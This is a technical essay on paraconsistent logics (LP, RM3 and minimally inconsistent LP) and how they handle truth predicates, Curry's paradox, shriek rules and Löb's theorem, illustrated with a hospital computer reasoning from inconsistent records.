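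The simplest restriction is to require T⟨A⟩ to match A only when A does not contain →. Priest does this for a language with a connective for consistency, and we can adapt his construction to RM3. If A contains →, we keep T⟨A⟩ at b. We run the stages as before for all other sentences, which contain only monotone connectives, so their values reach a fixed point. Then we calculate the values of the sentences with → from RM3's table. This step does not change any value of T, so the fixed point remains.

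For every sentence A without →, T⟨A⟩ and A now have the same value, which is all that ↔ requires. So the reasoner can accept

T⟨A⟩ ↔ A, for every sentence A that does not contain →.

These sentences include the liar, the truth-teller, and any sentence that mentions a conditional only by name, such as T⟨C⟩. Weaker principles still hold for sentences that contain →.

| Principle | A without → | A with → |
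|---|---|---|
| T⟨A⟩ ↔ A | holds | can fail |
| T⟨A⟩ ≡ A | holds | holds |
| Capture, from A to T⟨A⟩ | valid | valid |
| Release, from T⟨A⟩ to A | valid | can fail |

Release, the inference from T⟨C⟩ to C, fails for Curry's sentence C, which is T⟨C⟩ → B. T⟨C⟩ has the value b, so if B has the value f, then C has the value of b → f, which is f in RM3. The reasoner therefore accepts that C is true but does not accept C.

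Capture holds for the sentences with → only because T⟨A⟩ is b for all of them, even the absurd ones. If we instead left T⟨A⟩ at f for these sentences, release would be valid for every sentence, since T⟨A⟩ → A is t when T⟨A⟩ is f, but capture and the material T-schema would fail for some of them. Under these truth tables, we cannot have both capture and release.

In the hospital example, suppose a supervisor tells the computer that everything in the patient's file is true. If the file contains "she has a fever", the computer can infer that she has a fever. If it also contains the rule "if she has a fever, she needs a blood test", written with →, the computer cannot infer the rule from the supervisor's statement, although it could use the rule if it already accepted it. We could give the computer a second truth predicate for sentences with →, but that predicate would need its own restriction,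 and we would be building a hierarchy of the kind Tarski proposed for classical logic.

### The cost of expressing "just true"

An RM3 reasoner that also has a constant F with the value f can express "A is just true" as not-A → F. Let K be the sentence not-(not-T⟨K⟩ → F), or "this sentence is not just true". K is Scharp's revenge sentence written in the vocabulary of RM3.

| T⟨K⟩ | not-T⟨K⟩ → F | K | T⟨K⟩ ↔ K |
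|---|---|---|---|
| t | t | f | f |
| b | f | t | f |
| f | f | t | f |

No value satisfies the T-schema for K. Without F, the full schema in RM3 allowed assignments on which every sentence held. With F, no assignment satisfies the schema, so the theory is again trivial.

K would not be a problem if we required only capture and release, or wrote the schema with ⇒, because T⟨K⟩ could then be b while K is t. But a reasoner that can express "just true" can also express "only false", because "A is only false" means that not-A is just true. Let D be the sentence T⟨D⟩ → F, or "this sentence is only false", which is Curry's sentence with F in place of B. If T⟨D⟩ is t or b, then D is f, and if T⟨D⟩ is f, then D is t, so capture and release cannot both hold.

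We can get the same result without adding a conditional. If LP had a connective J for "just true", the formula J(not-A) would have the same truth table as the connective N, which kept the stages from reaching a fixed point. A reasoner can therefore have capture and release for its whole language, or a way to express "just true", but not both.

Thomas (2018), in *LP⇒*, reaches a similar conclusion about a different extension of LP. Thomas's conditional, written here as ⇛ to distinguish it from ⇒, is t if the consequent is at least as true as the antecedent, and f otherwise. It differs from RM3's conditional only when both parts are b, where RM3 gives b and Thomas's table gives t. Because of this difference, a formula whose atoms are all b need not be b, and the reasoner does not need F to express "just true". A ⇛ A is always t, so "(A ⇛ A) ⇛ A" is t if A is t, and f otherwise. Thomas also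 proves that the language, with constants for the three values, can express every three-valued truth table.

This includes the table for "only false", so sentence D returns. Thomas gives a version for sets, using the set of all things for which "x is a member of x" is only false, and notes that a T-schema leads to a similar paradox. For sets, he would forbid the strong conditional in the defining formulas, which he thinks leaves a usable set theory. He rejects the same restriction on the T-schema because it would defeat the schema's purpose, and concludes that his logic is not an appropriate setting for a T-schema. His conclusion seems too strong if the purpose is to let a reasoner endorse its arithmetical axioms, since these contain no strong conditional. But his objection is fair if a restricted schema is meant as an account of truth in general.

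Priest doubts losing "just true" matters much, since whatever the logic, asserting that a theory is consistent does not make it so. Gottlob Frege's system of arithmetic was inconsistent, and an extra axiom stating its consistency would not have fixed it.

Even so, Priest tentatively prefers to have a connective for consistency. He compares three ways of keeping the material T-schema. The first has a transparent truth predicate and no conditional that detaches, like the LP reasoner at the fixed point. The second has capture, release and a detachable conditional that is not truth-functional, but it cannot express consistency. The third, which he favours, expresses consistency and allows a detachable conditional, but gives up release as a general rule. A reasoner using the third cannot infer A from T⟨A⟩ alone, but it can once it has also established that T⟨A⟩ is consistent. T⟨A⟩ then has the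 value t, so the material schema requires A to be at least b.

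## Can the lost inferences be recovered without triviality?

Feferman (1984) complained in *Toward useful type-free theories. I* that nobody can carry on sustained ordinary reasoning in logics this weak. The complaint is serious for LP because a mathematical proof may apply modus ponens dozens of times, and in LP any of those steps can fail. Adding the rule outright would bring back explosion, so a reply to Feferman has to restore modus ponens only in ordinary cases.

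### A qualified modus ponens

LP does have a valid rule that resembles modus ponens. From A and A ⊃ B, we may infer

B or (A and not-A).

Suppose both premises are designated. If A is t, then not-A is f, so "not-A or B" can be designated only if B is. If A is b, then "A and not-A" is also b. The conclusion is therefore designated in both cases. The hospital computer used this rule when it inferred "C or (H and not-H)", meaning that either the patient needs a blood test or the claim about her fever is a glut.

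Beall states a more general result. B follows classically from some premises if and only if LP yields "B, or p and not-p, or q and not-q, ...", with one exception of the form "p and not-p" for each atom p in the premises. To prove the left-to-right direction, we consider any assignment that makes the premises designated. If one of their atoms is b, the exception for that atom holds. Otherwise all their atoms are t or f, and we can change every other atom that is b to t without affecting the premises. The assignment is now classical, so B is t. Changing those atoms back to b leaves B at t or turns it into b, so B is designated under the original assignment. The converse holds because no exception can hold under a classical assignment.

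Every classically valid argument therefore has a weaker form that is valid in LP. If the premises contradict each other, the weaker conclusion adds nothing to them. For example, from p and not-p, LP yields "B or (p and not-p)".

In other cases the reasoner has a choice. If it accepts A and A ⊃ B, it must accept "(A and not-A) or B", but LP doesn't let it infer either disjunct alone. Beall advises rejecting "A and not-A", as people ordinarily reject contradictions, and so accepting B. A reasoner that thinks A is a glut, as it may if A is the liar sentence, should instead accept "A and not-A" and draw no conclusion about B.

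### Minimally inconsistent LP

Priest built this preference for consistency into a logic, *minimally inconsistent LP*, in 1991. An assignment's gluts are the atoms to which it gives b, and one assignment is more consistent than another if its gluts are a proper subset of the other's. A minimally inconsistent model of some premises is an assignment that makes them all designated when no more consistent assignment does. An inference is valid in minimally inconsistent LP if its conclusion is designated in every minimally inconsistent model of its premises, whereas LP requires this of every assignment that makes the premises designated.

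Take the premises p and "not-p or q". Five assignments make both designated.

| p | q | Gluts | Minimal for p, "not-p or q"? | Minimal once we add not-p? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | t | none | yes | not a model |
| t | b | q | no | not a model |
| b | t | p | no | yes |
| b | b | p, q | no | no |
| b | f | p | no | yes |

Only the first assignment is minimal, and q is t there, so q follows. If we add not-p, then p must be b. Two minimal models remain, and q is f in one of them, so q no longer follows. Logicians call a consequence relation non-monotonic if new premises can remove old conclusions in this way. (The monotone connectives of LP are a different matter.)

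If the premises are consistent, their minimal models are exactly their classical models, and all the classical conclusions follow. Contradictions about unrelated matters do not block an inference. Given the hospital computer's five beliefs, only O, the disputed claim about the patient's date of birth, has to be a glut. So C (she needs a blood test) follows and V (she is due a vaccine) does not, which seems right.

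Priest compares such inferences with assuming that a dog has four legs. Most dogs do, so we are entitled to assume it of any dog until we learn otherwise. Similarly, he thinks gluts are rare, so we may assume that a given sentence is not a glut until we have evidence that it is.

The drawback is that validity no longer depends on logical form alone. If we replace q with "q and not-q" in the example above, the premises become p and "not-p or (q and not-q)". The conclusion "q and not-q" does not follow, because a model in which only p is a glut is just as minimal as one in which only q is.

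### Is Priest's reassurance enough?

A stronger logic might trivialize some theories that are not trivial in LP. Priest offered a proof that this never happens, a result he called Reassurance. The proof works for sentences without quantifiers, but in 2011 Marcel Crabbé found a counterexample that uses quantifiers. One premise is that everything is a glut with respect to P or with respect to Q, and the other is that something is a glut with respect to both. In LP these premises do not imply that everything is P, since there could be a second object that is a glut only with respect to Q and is simply not P. But every additional object adds another contradiction, so the minimal model has one object, and every sentence holds in it. Priest's repair is to revert to ordinary LP whenever all the minimal models are trivial.

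Beall (2012), in *Why Priest's reassurance is not reassuring*, objects that triviality is the worst thing that can happen to a theory, but not the only bad thing. The premise "(p and not-p) or r" is consistent, so only its classical models count, and r follows. But if p is in fact a glut and r is false (Beall's r is "Priest is a scrambled egg"), this inference leads from a true premise to a false conclusion.

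One might apply the logic only to theories that contain at least one disjunct of every disjunction they contain. A theory with "p and not-p" would then block the inference, and a theory with r would not need it. But every LP theory contains "A or not-A" for each A, so such a theory would have to contain A or its negation for every A. Beall sees nothing left for minimally inconsistent LP to add to it.

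The same example shows that we cannot chain these inferences. "p and not-p" yields "(p and not-p) or r", which yields r when it is the only premise, but "p and not-p" does not yield r. A reasoner that stores a lemma and forgets the premises behind it could therefore reach conclusions that those premises do not support.

Beall's objection refutes the claim that minimally inconsistent LP preserves truth on every subject. It is less serious for a default rule, which everyone expects to fail occasionally. But for a self-referential reasoner, Curry's paradox produces misleading premises of this kind. Let P be "the patient is allergic to penicillin" and let K be the Curry sentence T⟨K⟩ ⊃ P. An LP reasoner with a transparent truth predicate accepts both T⟨K⟩ and T⟨K⟩ ⊃ P, whether or not the patient is allergic. These two premises are consistent, so on their own they yield P in minimally inconsistent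 LP, and the reasoner concludes from a paradox that the patient is allergic.

Another Curry sentence, M, which is T⟨M⟩ ⊃ not-P, can block the inference to P. If we add T⟨M⟩ and T⟨M⟩ ⊃ not-P to the premises, P no longer follows, because one minimal model makes T⟨K⟩ the only glut and P false. This truth-table calculation covers only four premises. For a full theory of truth, Priest leaves open whether his version of the logic has any minimally inconsistent models of the truth predicate. He reports that a variant by Diderik Batens, which measures inconsistency differently, does have them.

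### Shriek rules

A reasoner may be confident that a whole subject is consistent, but it cannot express this confidence in a sentence of LP, because any such sentence could also be a glut. In *Shrieking against gluts*, Beall (2013) proposes expressing it as a rule instead. Logicians write A! for "A and not-A" and call the exclamation mark "shriek". The shriek rule for a predicate lets a reasoner infer any sentence from the claim that the predicate is both true and false of something. The rule is added to a particular theory, just as a theory of knowledge may include a rule for inferring A from "she knows that A".

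With a shriek rule for "has a fever", the hospital computer can complete its inference to the blood test. It already has "C or (H and not-H)". "H and not-H" now implies everything, including C, so C follows by cases. If a theory has shriek rules for all its predicates, its only models are classical ones and the trivial model in which every sentence holds, so all its classical consequences follow.

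Priest had earlier suggested that a dialetheist can rule out A by asserting A → ⊥, where ⊥ implies everything and → expresses entailment. Beall points out that this conditional is almost never true. "Paris is in Spain" is just false, but it does not *entail* that the moon is made of cheese. A shriek rule commits the reasoner only to abandoning its theory if the contradiction appears in it, so it requires no such entailment.

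A shriek rule is not a sentence, so the diagonal lemma cannot turn it into a new liar. In the fixed-point model for LP with a transparent truth predicate, every arithmetical sentence is t or f, so adding shriek rules for the arithmetical vocabulary does not cause triviality. A self-referential reasoner can therefore do arithmetic classically and keep capture, release and the liar, provided it has no shriek rule for "true". Without that rule, it still lacks modus ponens for many sentences about truth.

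If the declaration is wrong, the theory becomes trivial. Beall replies that classical logicians are in the same position, since classical logic also excludes contradictions only by making everything follow from them. The comparison is fair, but the hospital chose a paraconsistent logic to avoid triviality. The table shows what the computer can infer before and after a nurse enters not-H (the patient has no fever).

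| Method | From the original five beliefs | After the nurse enters not-H |
|---|---|---|
| LP | "C or (H and not-H)", but not C | no change |
| RM3, with both rules written with → | C and V | C and V |
| Minimally inconsistent LP | C | C no longer follows |
| LP with a shriek rule for "has a fever" | C | every sentence |

Scharp argues that shriek rules fail to solve the dialetheist's problem with "just true". *Shrieking, Just False and Exclusion* (2015) separates the problem of calling something just false from the problem of excluding a claim, and argues that the rules help with neither. These objections concern what a dialetheist can mean or convey. A reasoner that only wants to recover its classical inferences can accept both objections and still use the rules.

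### Living without detachment

Beall thinks that the loss of modus ponens sounds worse than it is. He relies on Gilbert Harman's distinction between entailment, which is a relation between sentences, and reasoning, in which people should revise their beliefs by keeping as many as possible while making the whole more coherent. Even in classical logic, someone who accepts A and A ⊃ B need not accept B. If B turns out to be absurd, she may give up A instead. The entailment requires only that she not accept the premises while rejecting the conclusion.

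On this view, anyone who infers B from A and A ⊃ B has always made an additional judgement, which Beall identifies as the rejection of "A and not-A". People hardly notice this judgement because they reject nearly all contradictions without hesitation.

This is a good account of belief, but Feferman's complaint was also about proof. A mathematician wants to know that her theorem holds if her axioms do. The general result about exceptions helps here, because she can reason classically throughout and reject all the gluts on the list together at the end, rather than rejecting a contradiction at each step. Nobody expects any of these gluts to occur in arithmetic, but some do occur in a theory of truth, and Beall gives no method for deciding which to reject. People may manage by judgement, but a computer needs a rule. The obvious candidate is Priest's minimally inconsistent LP, which Beall has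 argued against.

In *What If?*, Priest explores what would follow if ⊃ were the only conditional, without endorsing the idea. All detachment would then be fallible. He doesn't mind this much, since philosophers of science have long accepted that any theory, and any observation, may need revision. He is more worried that ⊃ is a poor translation of "if". For example, not-(A ⊃ B) entails A, so from "it is not the case that if there is a good god, the prayers of evil people will be answered" we could infer that there is a good god. And from "if John is in Paris he is in France, and if he is in Istanbul he is in Turkey", we could infer that either he is in Turkey if he is in Paris, or he is in France if he is in Istanbul.

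The truth tables show that RM3's → also validates both of these inferences, so a conditional that detaches does not necessarily mean "if".

A language without detachment must also be unable to define a conditional that detaches. Greg Restall argued in 2006 that infinitely long disjunctions would make such a conditional definable. Let "if B then C" be the disjunction of all sentences that, together with B, entail C. This conditional detaches and contracts, so with a transparent truth predicate it leads to Curry's paradox. Priest answers that the definition is circular, because what entails C depends in part on the rules for the new conditional. Even if the definition were not circular, a reasoner whose sentences are all finite could not write it down.

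Pleitz (2016), in *Paradoxes of expression*, constructs a different Curry-like paradox for Priest's detachment-free framework and argues that it threatens to make the framework trivial. The fixed-point model shows that LP with only arithmetic and a transparent truth predicate added is not trivial, so Pleitz's paradox must use further principles, presumably about what sentences express. If so, a reasoner without detachment can use "true" without triviality, but some other words it uses to describe its language may still lead to it.

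### Conditionals that detach but do not contract

Most defenders of gluts have tried instead to find a better conditional. Curry's proof needs both detachment and contraction. Beall and Ripley note that contraction looks less secure than the other steps, so it is the natural one to give up. Richard Routley, Priest, and Beall in his earlier work developed glut theories without contraction. Ross Brady and Hartry Field also gave up contraction, but kept their theories consistent by rejecting excluded middle.

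The usual construction evaluates sentences at many worlds. At a normal world, A → B holds if B holds at every world where A does. At a non-normal world, conditionals follow a different rule, so A and A → B may both hold without B. An inference is valid if it never fails at a normal world.

Detachment is then valid. If A and A → B hold at a normal world, B must hold there too, because A → B requires B to hold wherever A does. To see how contraction fails, suppose that A holds only at a non-normal world w, where A → B also holds but B does not. At any normal world, A → (A → B) holds, since A → B holds wherever A does. But A → B fails there, because A holds at w and B does not.

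In *Truth Without Detachment*, Beall (2011) reports that theories of truth with such conditionals do have proofs of non-triviality, which is an advantage over RM3. He nevertheless abandoned the approach for several reasons. It requires an explanation of what non-normal worlds are, and no sentence of the language is true at exactly the normal ones. The conditionals also behave badly in generalisations such as "everything she said is true", which are a main reason for having a truth predicate. Beall is troubled most that such a theory has to treat the liar as a glut but Curry's sentence as something else.

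The reasoner also cannot say that valid arguments preserve truth, at least in the most natural sense. Modus ponens is valid, so preserving truth would mean that if A and A → B are both true, then B is true. With a transparent truth predicate this becomes

(A and (A → B)) → B.

Priest shows that the sentence (A ∧ (A → B)) → B brings contraction back. Suppose A → (A → B). Since A → A also holds, A implies A ∧ (A → B), which implies B by that sentence, so A → B. A reasoner whose conditional avoids contraction can therefore use modus ponens but cannot use this sentence to state that the rule is reliable.

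Not every relevance logic is suitable. Anderson and Belnap's R allows contraction, so it leads to Curry's paradox. Dropping contraction does not always make a theory safe for arithmetic. According to notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one early candidate makes Peano arithmetic omega-inconsistent. An omega-inconsistent theory proves of each number that it has some property, and also proves that some number lacks it.

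### The validity version of Curry's paradox

Curry's paradox does not need a conditional. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry’s Paradox* (2017), the notion of consequence it uses may be a connective or a predicate. Beall and Julien Murzi used the predicate "valid" with two principles, VP and VD. VP lets us assert that the argument from A to C is valid once we have derived C from A. VD lets us infer C from A together with the claim that the argument from A to C is valid. Let W be the sentence "the argument from W to B is valid".

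1. Suppose W.
2. The argument from W to B is valid. (this is W)
3. B. (from lines 1 and 2, by VD)
4. The argument from W to B is valid. (by VP, since lines 1 to 3 derive B from W)
5. W. (this is line 4)
6. B. (from lines 4 and 5, by VD)

The proof uses neither negation nor a conditional, so giving up explosion, material detachment or contraction for → does not block it. Beall and Murzi responded by restricting *structural* contraction. Line 3 uses the assumption W twice, and on their view a conclusion that follows from two uses of an assumption need not follow from one.

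In *Disarming a Paradox of Validity*, Field thinks this is unnecessary because he finds no reading of "valid" on which VP and VD both hold. If "valid" means "necessarily preserves truth", the paradox is about truth and the usual responses to Curry apply. If it means "provable", the answer depends on the axioms.

| "The argument from A to C is valid" means that C is provable from A by | VP | VD |
|---|---|---|
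| first-order logic alone | fails | fails |
| the mathematical axioms that the reasoner itself uses | holds | fails, if the axioms are consistent |
| weaker axioms that the reasoner can prove sound | fails | holds |

In the second row, VD would let the reasoner infer C from the claim that C is provable in its own theory. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out for a consistent theory of the usual kind. In the third row, the reasoner can trust the weaker theory but may prove things that theory cannot, so VP fails. Field thinks the third reading may be the most interesting, because nobody could recognise a complete description of our informal reasoning as correct.

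Field's reply is convincing for consistent theories, but it does not show what happens if a reasoner that tolerates contradictions adopts VD for its own proofs. The derivation above shows that such a reasoner proves everything if it has structural contraction and both VP and VD as unrestricted rules. Priest responds by connecting "valid" with entailment only by a material biconditional, which does not detach, so the reasoner never gets VD.

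### How much mathematics does a weaker logic lose?

Some of what we lose by giving up classical logic can be measured. Halbach and Nicolai's *On the costs of nonclassical logic* compares two theories that add Kripke's notion of truth to Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers. Feferman's theory, KF, describes this notion in classical logic. Halbach and Horsten's theory, PKF, describes it in a logic that allows both gluts and gaps. PKF has capture and release for every sentence, which a classical theory such as KF cannot have.

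When Halbach and Nicolai restrict mathematical induction to sentences without the truth predicate, KF and PKF prove exactly the same sentences to be true. When they extend induction to sentences with the truth predicate, KF proves many purely arithmetical theorems that PKF does not.

Logicians measure such differences by how far each theory can extend induction into the transfinite ordinals, the numbers that continue counting past all the finite ones. KF reaches the ordinal φ_ε₀(0), and PKF only the much smaller φ_ω(0). Both are well beyond ε₀, the ordinal for Peano arithmetic. PKF therefore keeps all of ordinary arithmetic but loses some of the further theorems that a theory of truth can add.

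Halbach and Nicolai conclude that the change of logic damages mathematical reasoning rather than the theory of truth. Mathematicians use induction in every subject without asking for a new justification, but PKF makes an exception for semantics. They admit that this won't persuade someone who thinks classical logic is wrong about truth, since on that view unrestricted classical induction was never legitimate. The result also doesn't measure LP itself because, unlike LP, PKF's logic allows gaps and requires inferences to preserve falsity from conclusion to premises as well as truth from premises to conclusion.

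A stronger conditional can make up the loss. *Nonclassical truth with classical strength* (Fischer, Nicolai and Dopico Fernandez, 2020) formulates PKF in HYPE, a logic studied by Hannes Leitgeb that adds a conditional to "not", "and" and "or". The resulting theory is as strong as KF and still correct for Kripke's fixed-point models. HYPE's conditional detaches and contracts, so because of Curry's paradox the reasoner cannot have capture and release for every sentence containing that conditional. As with RM3, the reasoner can use the stronger conditional as long as its truth predicate does not have to cover sentences containing it.

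## What happens to Löb's theorem in LP and RM3?

A reasoner that trusts its proofs should accept, for each sentence A, that if A is provable then A. Löb's theorem says how much of this reflection schema a classical theory of arithmetic can prove. If we write ⊢ A for "the theory proves A", the theorem is:

If ⊢ Prov⟨A⟩ → A, then ⊢ A.

By Löb's theorem, the theory proves reflection for a sentence A, "if A is provable, then A", only if it proves A. It proves "if 2 + 2 = 4 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 4" because it proves 2 + 2 = 4. But unless it proves Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, it cannot prove that the conjecture holds if provable. If A is 0 = 1, reflection amounts classically to the claim that 0 = 1 is not provable, and the theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its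 own consistency.

Martin Löb published the theorem in 1955 to answer a question from Leon Henkin, who had asked whether a sentence H equivalent to its own provability, ⊢ H ↔ Prov⟨H⟩, is provable. The equivalence includes Prov⟨H⟩ → H, which is reflection for H, so by Löb's theorem a classical theory proves H.

### The derivability conditions

Gödel only sketched a proof of his second incompleteness theorem and never published the details he had promised. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays gave the first full proof, organised around a few conditions on the provability predicate. Löb later simplified these to three conditions, as *Some abstract versions of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem based on non-classical logics* (Beklemishev and Shamkanov, 2016) recounts.

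- **D1.** If the theory proves A, it also proves that A is provable. In symbols, if ⊢ A, then ⊢ Prov⟨A⟩.
- **D2.** The theory proves that provable sentences are closed under modus ponens. In symbols, ⊢ Prov⟨A → B⟩ → (Prov⟨A⟩ → Prov⟨B⟩).
- **D3.** The theory proves that if A is provable, then it is provable that A is provable. In symbols, ⊢ Prov⟨A⟩ → Prov⟨Prov⟨A⟩⟩.

D1 is a fact about the theory, whereas D2 and D3 require the theory to prove certain sentences. Peano arithmetic satisfies all three for the usual provability predicate.

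### The proof

Priest's essay for Inference gives the proof and names its logical steps. Suppose the theory proves reflection for A. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence S equivalent to "if S is provable, then A". For now, → may again be any conditional.

1. Prov⟨A⟩ → A. (assumption)
2. S ↔ (Prov⟨S⟩ → A). (diagonal lemma)
3. S → (Prov⟨S⟩ → A). (from line 2, left to right)
4. Prov⟨S → (Prov⟨S⟩ → A)⟩. (from line 3, by D1)
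5. Prov⟨S⟩ → Prov⟨Prov⟨S⟩ → A⟩. (from line 4 and D2, by **detachment**)
6. Prov⟨Prov⟨S⟩ → A⟩ → (Prov⟨Prov⟨S⟩⟩ → Prov⟨A⟩). (D2)
7. Prov⟨S⟩ → (Prov⟨Prov⟨S⟩⟩ → Prov⟨A⟩). (from lines 5 and 6, by **transitivity**)
8. Prov⟨Prov⟨S⟩⟩ → (Prov⟨S⟩ → Prov⟨A⟩). (from line 7, by **permutation**)
9. Prov⟨S⟩ → Prov⟨Prov⟨S⟩⟩. (D3)
10. Prov⟨S⟩ → (Prov⟨S⟩ → Prov⟨A⟩). (from lines 9 and 8, by **transitivity**)
11. Prov⟨S⟩ → Prov⟨A⟩. (from line 10, by **contraction**)
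12. Prov⟨S⟩ → A. (from lines 11 and 1, by **transitivity**)
13. (Prov⟨S⟩ → A) → S. (from line 2, right to left)
14. S. (from lines 12 and 13, by **detachment**)
15. Prov⟨S⟩. (from line 14, by D1)
16. A. (from lines 12 and 15, by **detachment**)

Permutation is the rule that takes A → (B → C) to B → (A → C). The proof does not use negation or explosion.

### The match with Curry's paradox

With truth in place of provability, this is nearly Curry's argument.

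| | Curry's paradox | Löb's theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Self-referential sentence | C, which is T⟨C⟩ → B | S, equivalent to Prov⟨S⟩ → A |
| Before contraction | T⟨C⟩ → (T⟨C⟩ → B) | Prov⟨S⟩ → (Prov⟨S⟩ → Prov⟨A⟩) |
| After contraction | T⟨C⟩ → B | Prov⟨S⟩ → Prov⟨A⟩, and then Prov⟨S⟩ → A by reflection |
| Next step | T⟨C⟩, by the T-schema | S, and then Prov⟨S⟩ by D1 |
| Conclusion | B | A |

Löb's proof is longer than Curry's because its assumptions about provability are weaker than the T-schema. Curry's argument uses both directions of the schema for C, while Löb's uses reflection only for A. Löb's proof assumes that a sentence implies its own provability only when the sentence is itself a claim about provability (D3, line 9). For any other sentence it relies on D1, which applies only once the theory has proved the sentence. A classical theory can therefore satisfy every assumption of the proof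 except line 1 and remain consistent, but if it proves line 1 for every A, it proves every A.

### What fails in LP

In LP we have to write reflection, the diagonal equivalence and the three derivability conditions with ⊃. The truth tables show which steps of the proof are valid for ⊃ and which are valid for the RM3 conditional.

| Rule | Lines | ⊃ in LP | → in RM3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From ↔ to one direction | 3, 13 | valid | valid |
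| Detachment | 5, 14, 16 | invalid | valid |
| Transitivity | 7, 10, 12 | invalid | valid |
| Permutation | 8 | valid | valid |
| Contraction | 11 | valid | valid |

Six steps therefore use a rule that is invalid in LP. At line 12, for example, if Prov⟨S⟩ is t, Prov⟨A⟩ is b and A is f, then lines 11 and 1 both have the value b, but Prov⟨S⟩ ⊃ A is f.

An invalid rule can still lead to a designated sentence, so the proof need not break at the first of these steps. Let A be f, and let every sentence of the form Prov⟨X⟩ be b. S can then be b as well, since b ⊃ f is b. Under this assignment lines 1 to 15 all have the value b, and line 16 has the value f. Curry's proof breaks at the same place in LP, in the last detachment. (The assignment tests only the propositional steps. It makes even "0 = 1 is provable" a glut, and it ignores the arithmetic that connects Prov with actual proofs.)

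D2 can be false of an LP theory. Suppose a theory proves both p and not-p. By addition it proves "not-p or q", which is p ⊃ q, for every q. If the theory is not trivial, it does not prove some q. For that q, it proves p and p ⊃ q but not q, so its theorems are not closed under modus ponens.

For example, take a theory with a finite list of axioms and axiom schemas, all of whose theorems hold in the fixed-point model, and suppose it proves both the liar sentence L and not-L. It also proves L ⊃ 0 = 1, but not 0 = 1. Now consider this instance of D2:

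Prov⟨L ⊃ 0 = 1⟩ ⊃ (Prov⟨L⟩ ⊃ Prov⟨0 = 1⟩).

These provability claims are about numbers, so each is t or f in the model. The first two are t and the last is f, so the whole sentence is f and the theory cannot prove it. A theory with gluts in its arithmetic might still prove the sentence, though it might also prove the sentence's negation.

Löb's theorem may still hold without D2, because the three conditions are sufficient for it but may not be necessary. *A note on derivability conditions* (2019) reports that Franco Montagna found two other conditions that also suffice. But the theorem fails for some LP theories, since some non-trivial arithmetics in LP prove reflection for every sentence.

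### Two guesses about the failure

In the 2015 online discussion, the participant who thought that RM3 could have the full T-schema also tried to explain why Löb's theorem fails in LP. They argued that the theorem must fail because LP with the T-schema is not trivial. They admitted that this argument does not identify the faulty step, and offered two guesses.

One was that the sentence form of modus ponens fails, that is,

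(A and (A → B)) → B.

This is wrong for ⊃. The sentence is valid in LP, which lacks only the *rule* that the proof uses. The truth tables show that it is also valid for RM3's → and for ⇒. The guess would fit the conditionals that Priest and others designed to detach without contracting, because the sentence brings contraction back for them.

The participant's other guess, which they thought more likely, was that a modal version of LP might lack the fixed point that the proof needs. In modal logic, □A can stand for "A is provable". Löb's theorem follows in a normal modal logic from the counterpart of D3 together with suitable fixed points, which are sentences such as S that are equivalent to a claim about their own provability. But arithmetic can supply S in LP too. If c names the sentence Prov(c) ⊃ A, then S is that sentence, and the required equivalence holds because every sentence is materially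 equivalent to itself.

The participant was closer to the answer in suspecting the word "normal". A normal modal logic must contain the counterpart of D2. *Arithmetical completeness theorems for monotonic modal logics* (2022) points out that the modal logic of a provability predicate without D2 does not contain even the weakest normal logic. The paper is about unusual provability predicates in arithmetic, such as Rosser predicates, but the same is true of LP theories that prove a glut. So the modal argument does not apply to these theories, whether or not they have fixed points.

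### Every step is valid in RM3

We already know that detachment, transitivity and contraction are valid for →. To check permutation, we can restate the table. A → B is t if not-A or B is t, otherwise f if either is f, and b if both are b. Applying this twice, we find that A → (B → C) is t if any of not-A, not-B and C is t, otherwise f if any is f, and b if all three are b. Swapping A and B doesn't change these conditions, so permutation is valid.

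Suppose a theory in RM3 satisfies D1 to D3 and proves the diagonal equivalence, all written with →. Then each step of Löb's proof is valid in RM3. If the theory also proves Prov⟨A⟩ → A for every A, it is trivial. This result requires neither a truth predicate nor a prior contradiction.

Switching to ⇒ throughout does not block the proof, because the proof contains no negation and every classically valid inference without negation is valid for ⇒. We can block it by writing only the reflection schema with ⊃. Lines 11 and 1 then give us Prov⟨S⟩ ⊃ A, but line 13 needs Prov⟨S⟩ → A, so we cannot reach S.

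Beklemishev and Shamkanov reach a similar result more abstractly for Gödel's second theorem. They find that the theorem requires some contraction, but only for sentences about provability. Löb's proof also uses contraction only once, on Prov⟨S⟩. They note that relevant logics have contraction, whereas Jean-Yves Girard's linear logic does not. Their general theorem assumes a conditional that satisfies the deduction theorem, so it does not apply directly to → with validity as RM3 defines it.

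### Do relevant arithmetics meet the conditions?

The result for RM3 is conditional, so we need to know whether any actual theory satisfies its premises. Robert Meyer developed R#, a relevant version of Peano arithmetic that extends the relevance logic R with axioms for zero, successor, addition and multiplication, and a rule of induction. Meyer (2021), in *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, also defines RM3#, which adds the extra axioms of RM3 to R#. He calls RM3# a curiosity, interesting mainly because its propositional part has only three truth values.

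RM3# is not trivial. In *Kurt Gödel and the Consistency of R##*, Meyer uses an arithmetic with only two numbers, 0 and 1, in which 1 + 1 = 0. He gives true equations of this arithmetic the value b and false ones f, and calculates the values of all other formulas from the RM3 tables. All theorems of R# are designated. Even the axiom that 0 is not a successor has the value b, though 0 is the successor of 1 in this arithmetic. But 0 = 1 has the value f, so it is not a theorem of R#. The argument also covers RM3#, because the tables validate its additional axioms.

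RM3# must therefore fail at least one of the premises that together lead to triviality. This is what we can say about each.

| Premise, written with → | R# and RM3# |
|---|---|
| Detachment, transitivity, permutation, contraction | valid |
| Diagonal equivalence | holds if we add a name for the sentence |
| D1 | holds for a suitable provability predicate |
| D2 and D3 | apparently no published proof |
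| Reflection for every A | impossible in RM3# if the others hold |

The diagonal equivalence follows from Meyer's theorem that if y = z, then B(y) ↔ B(z) for any formula B. We add a name c to the language, let S be the sentence Prov(c) → A, and add the equation c = ⟨S⟩. Replacing c by ⟨S⟩ in S then gives S ↔ (Prov⟨S⟩ → A). Without the name c, we would have to describe the substitution with a longer formula, and it is less clear that the equivalence would still hold with ↔.

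For D1 we can use a theorem that Yuri Matiyasevich completed in 1970, which lets us write "A is provable" as the claim that a certain equation has a solution in the natural numbers. If A is provable, the equation has a solution, and Meyer shows that R# proves every true claim of this kind. The proof verifies a particular solution by calculation, then infers that a solution exists.

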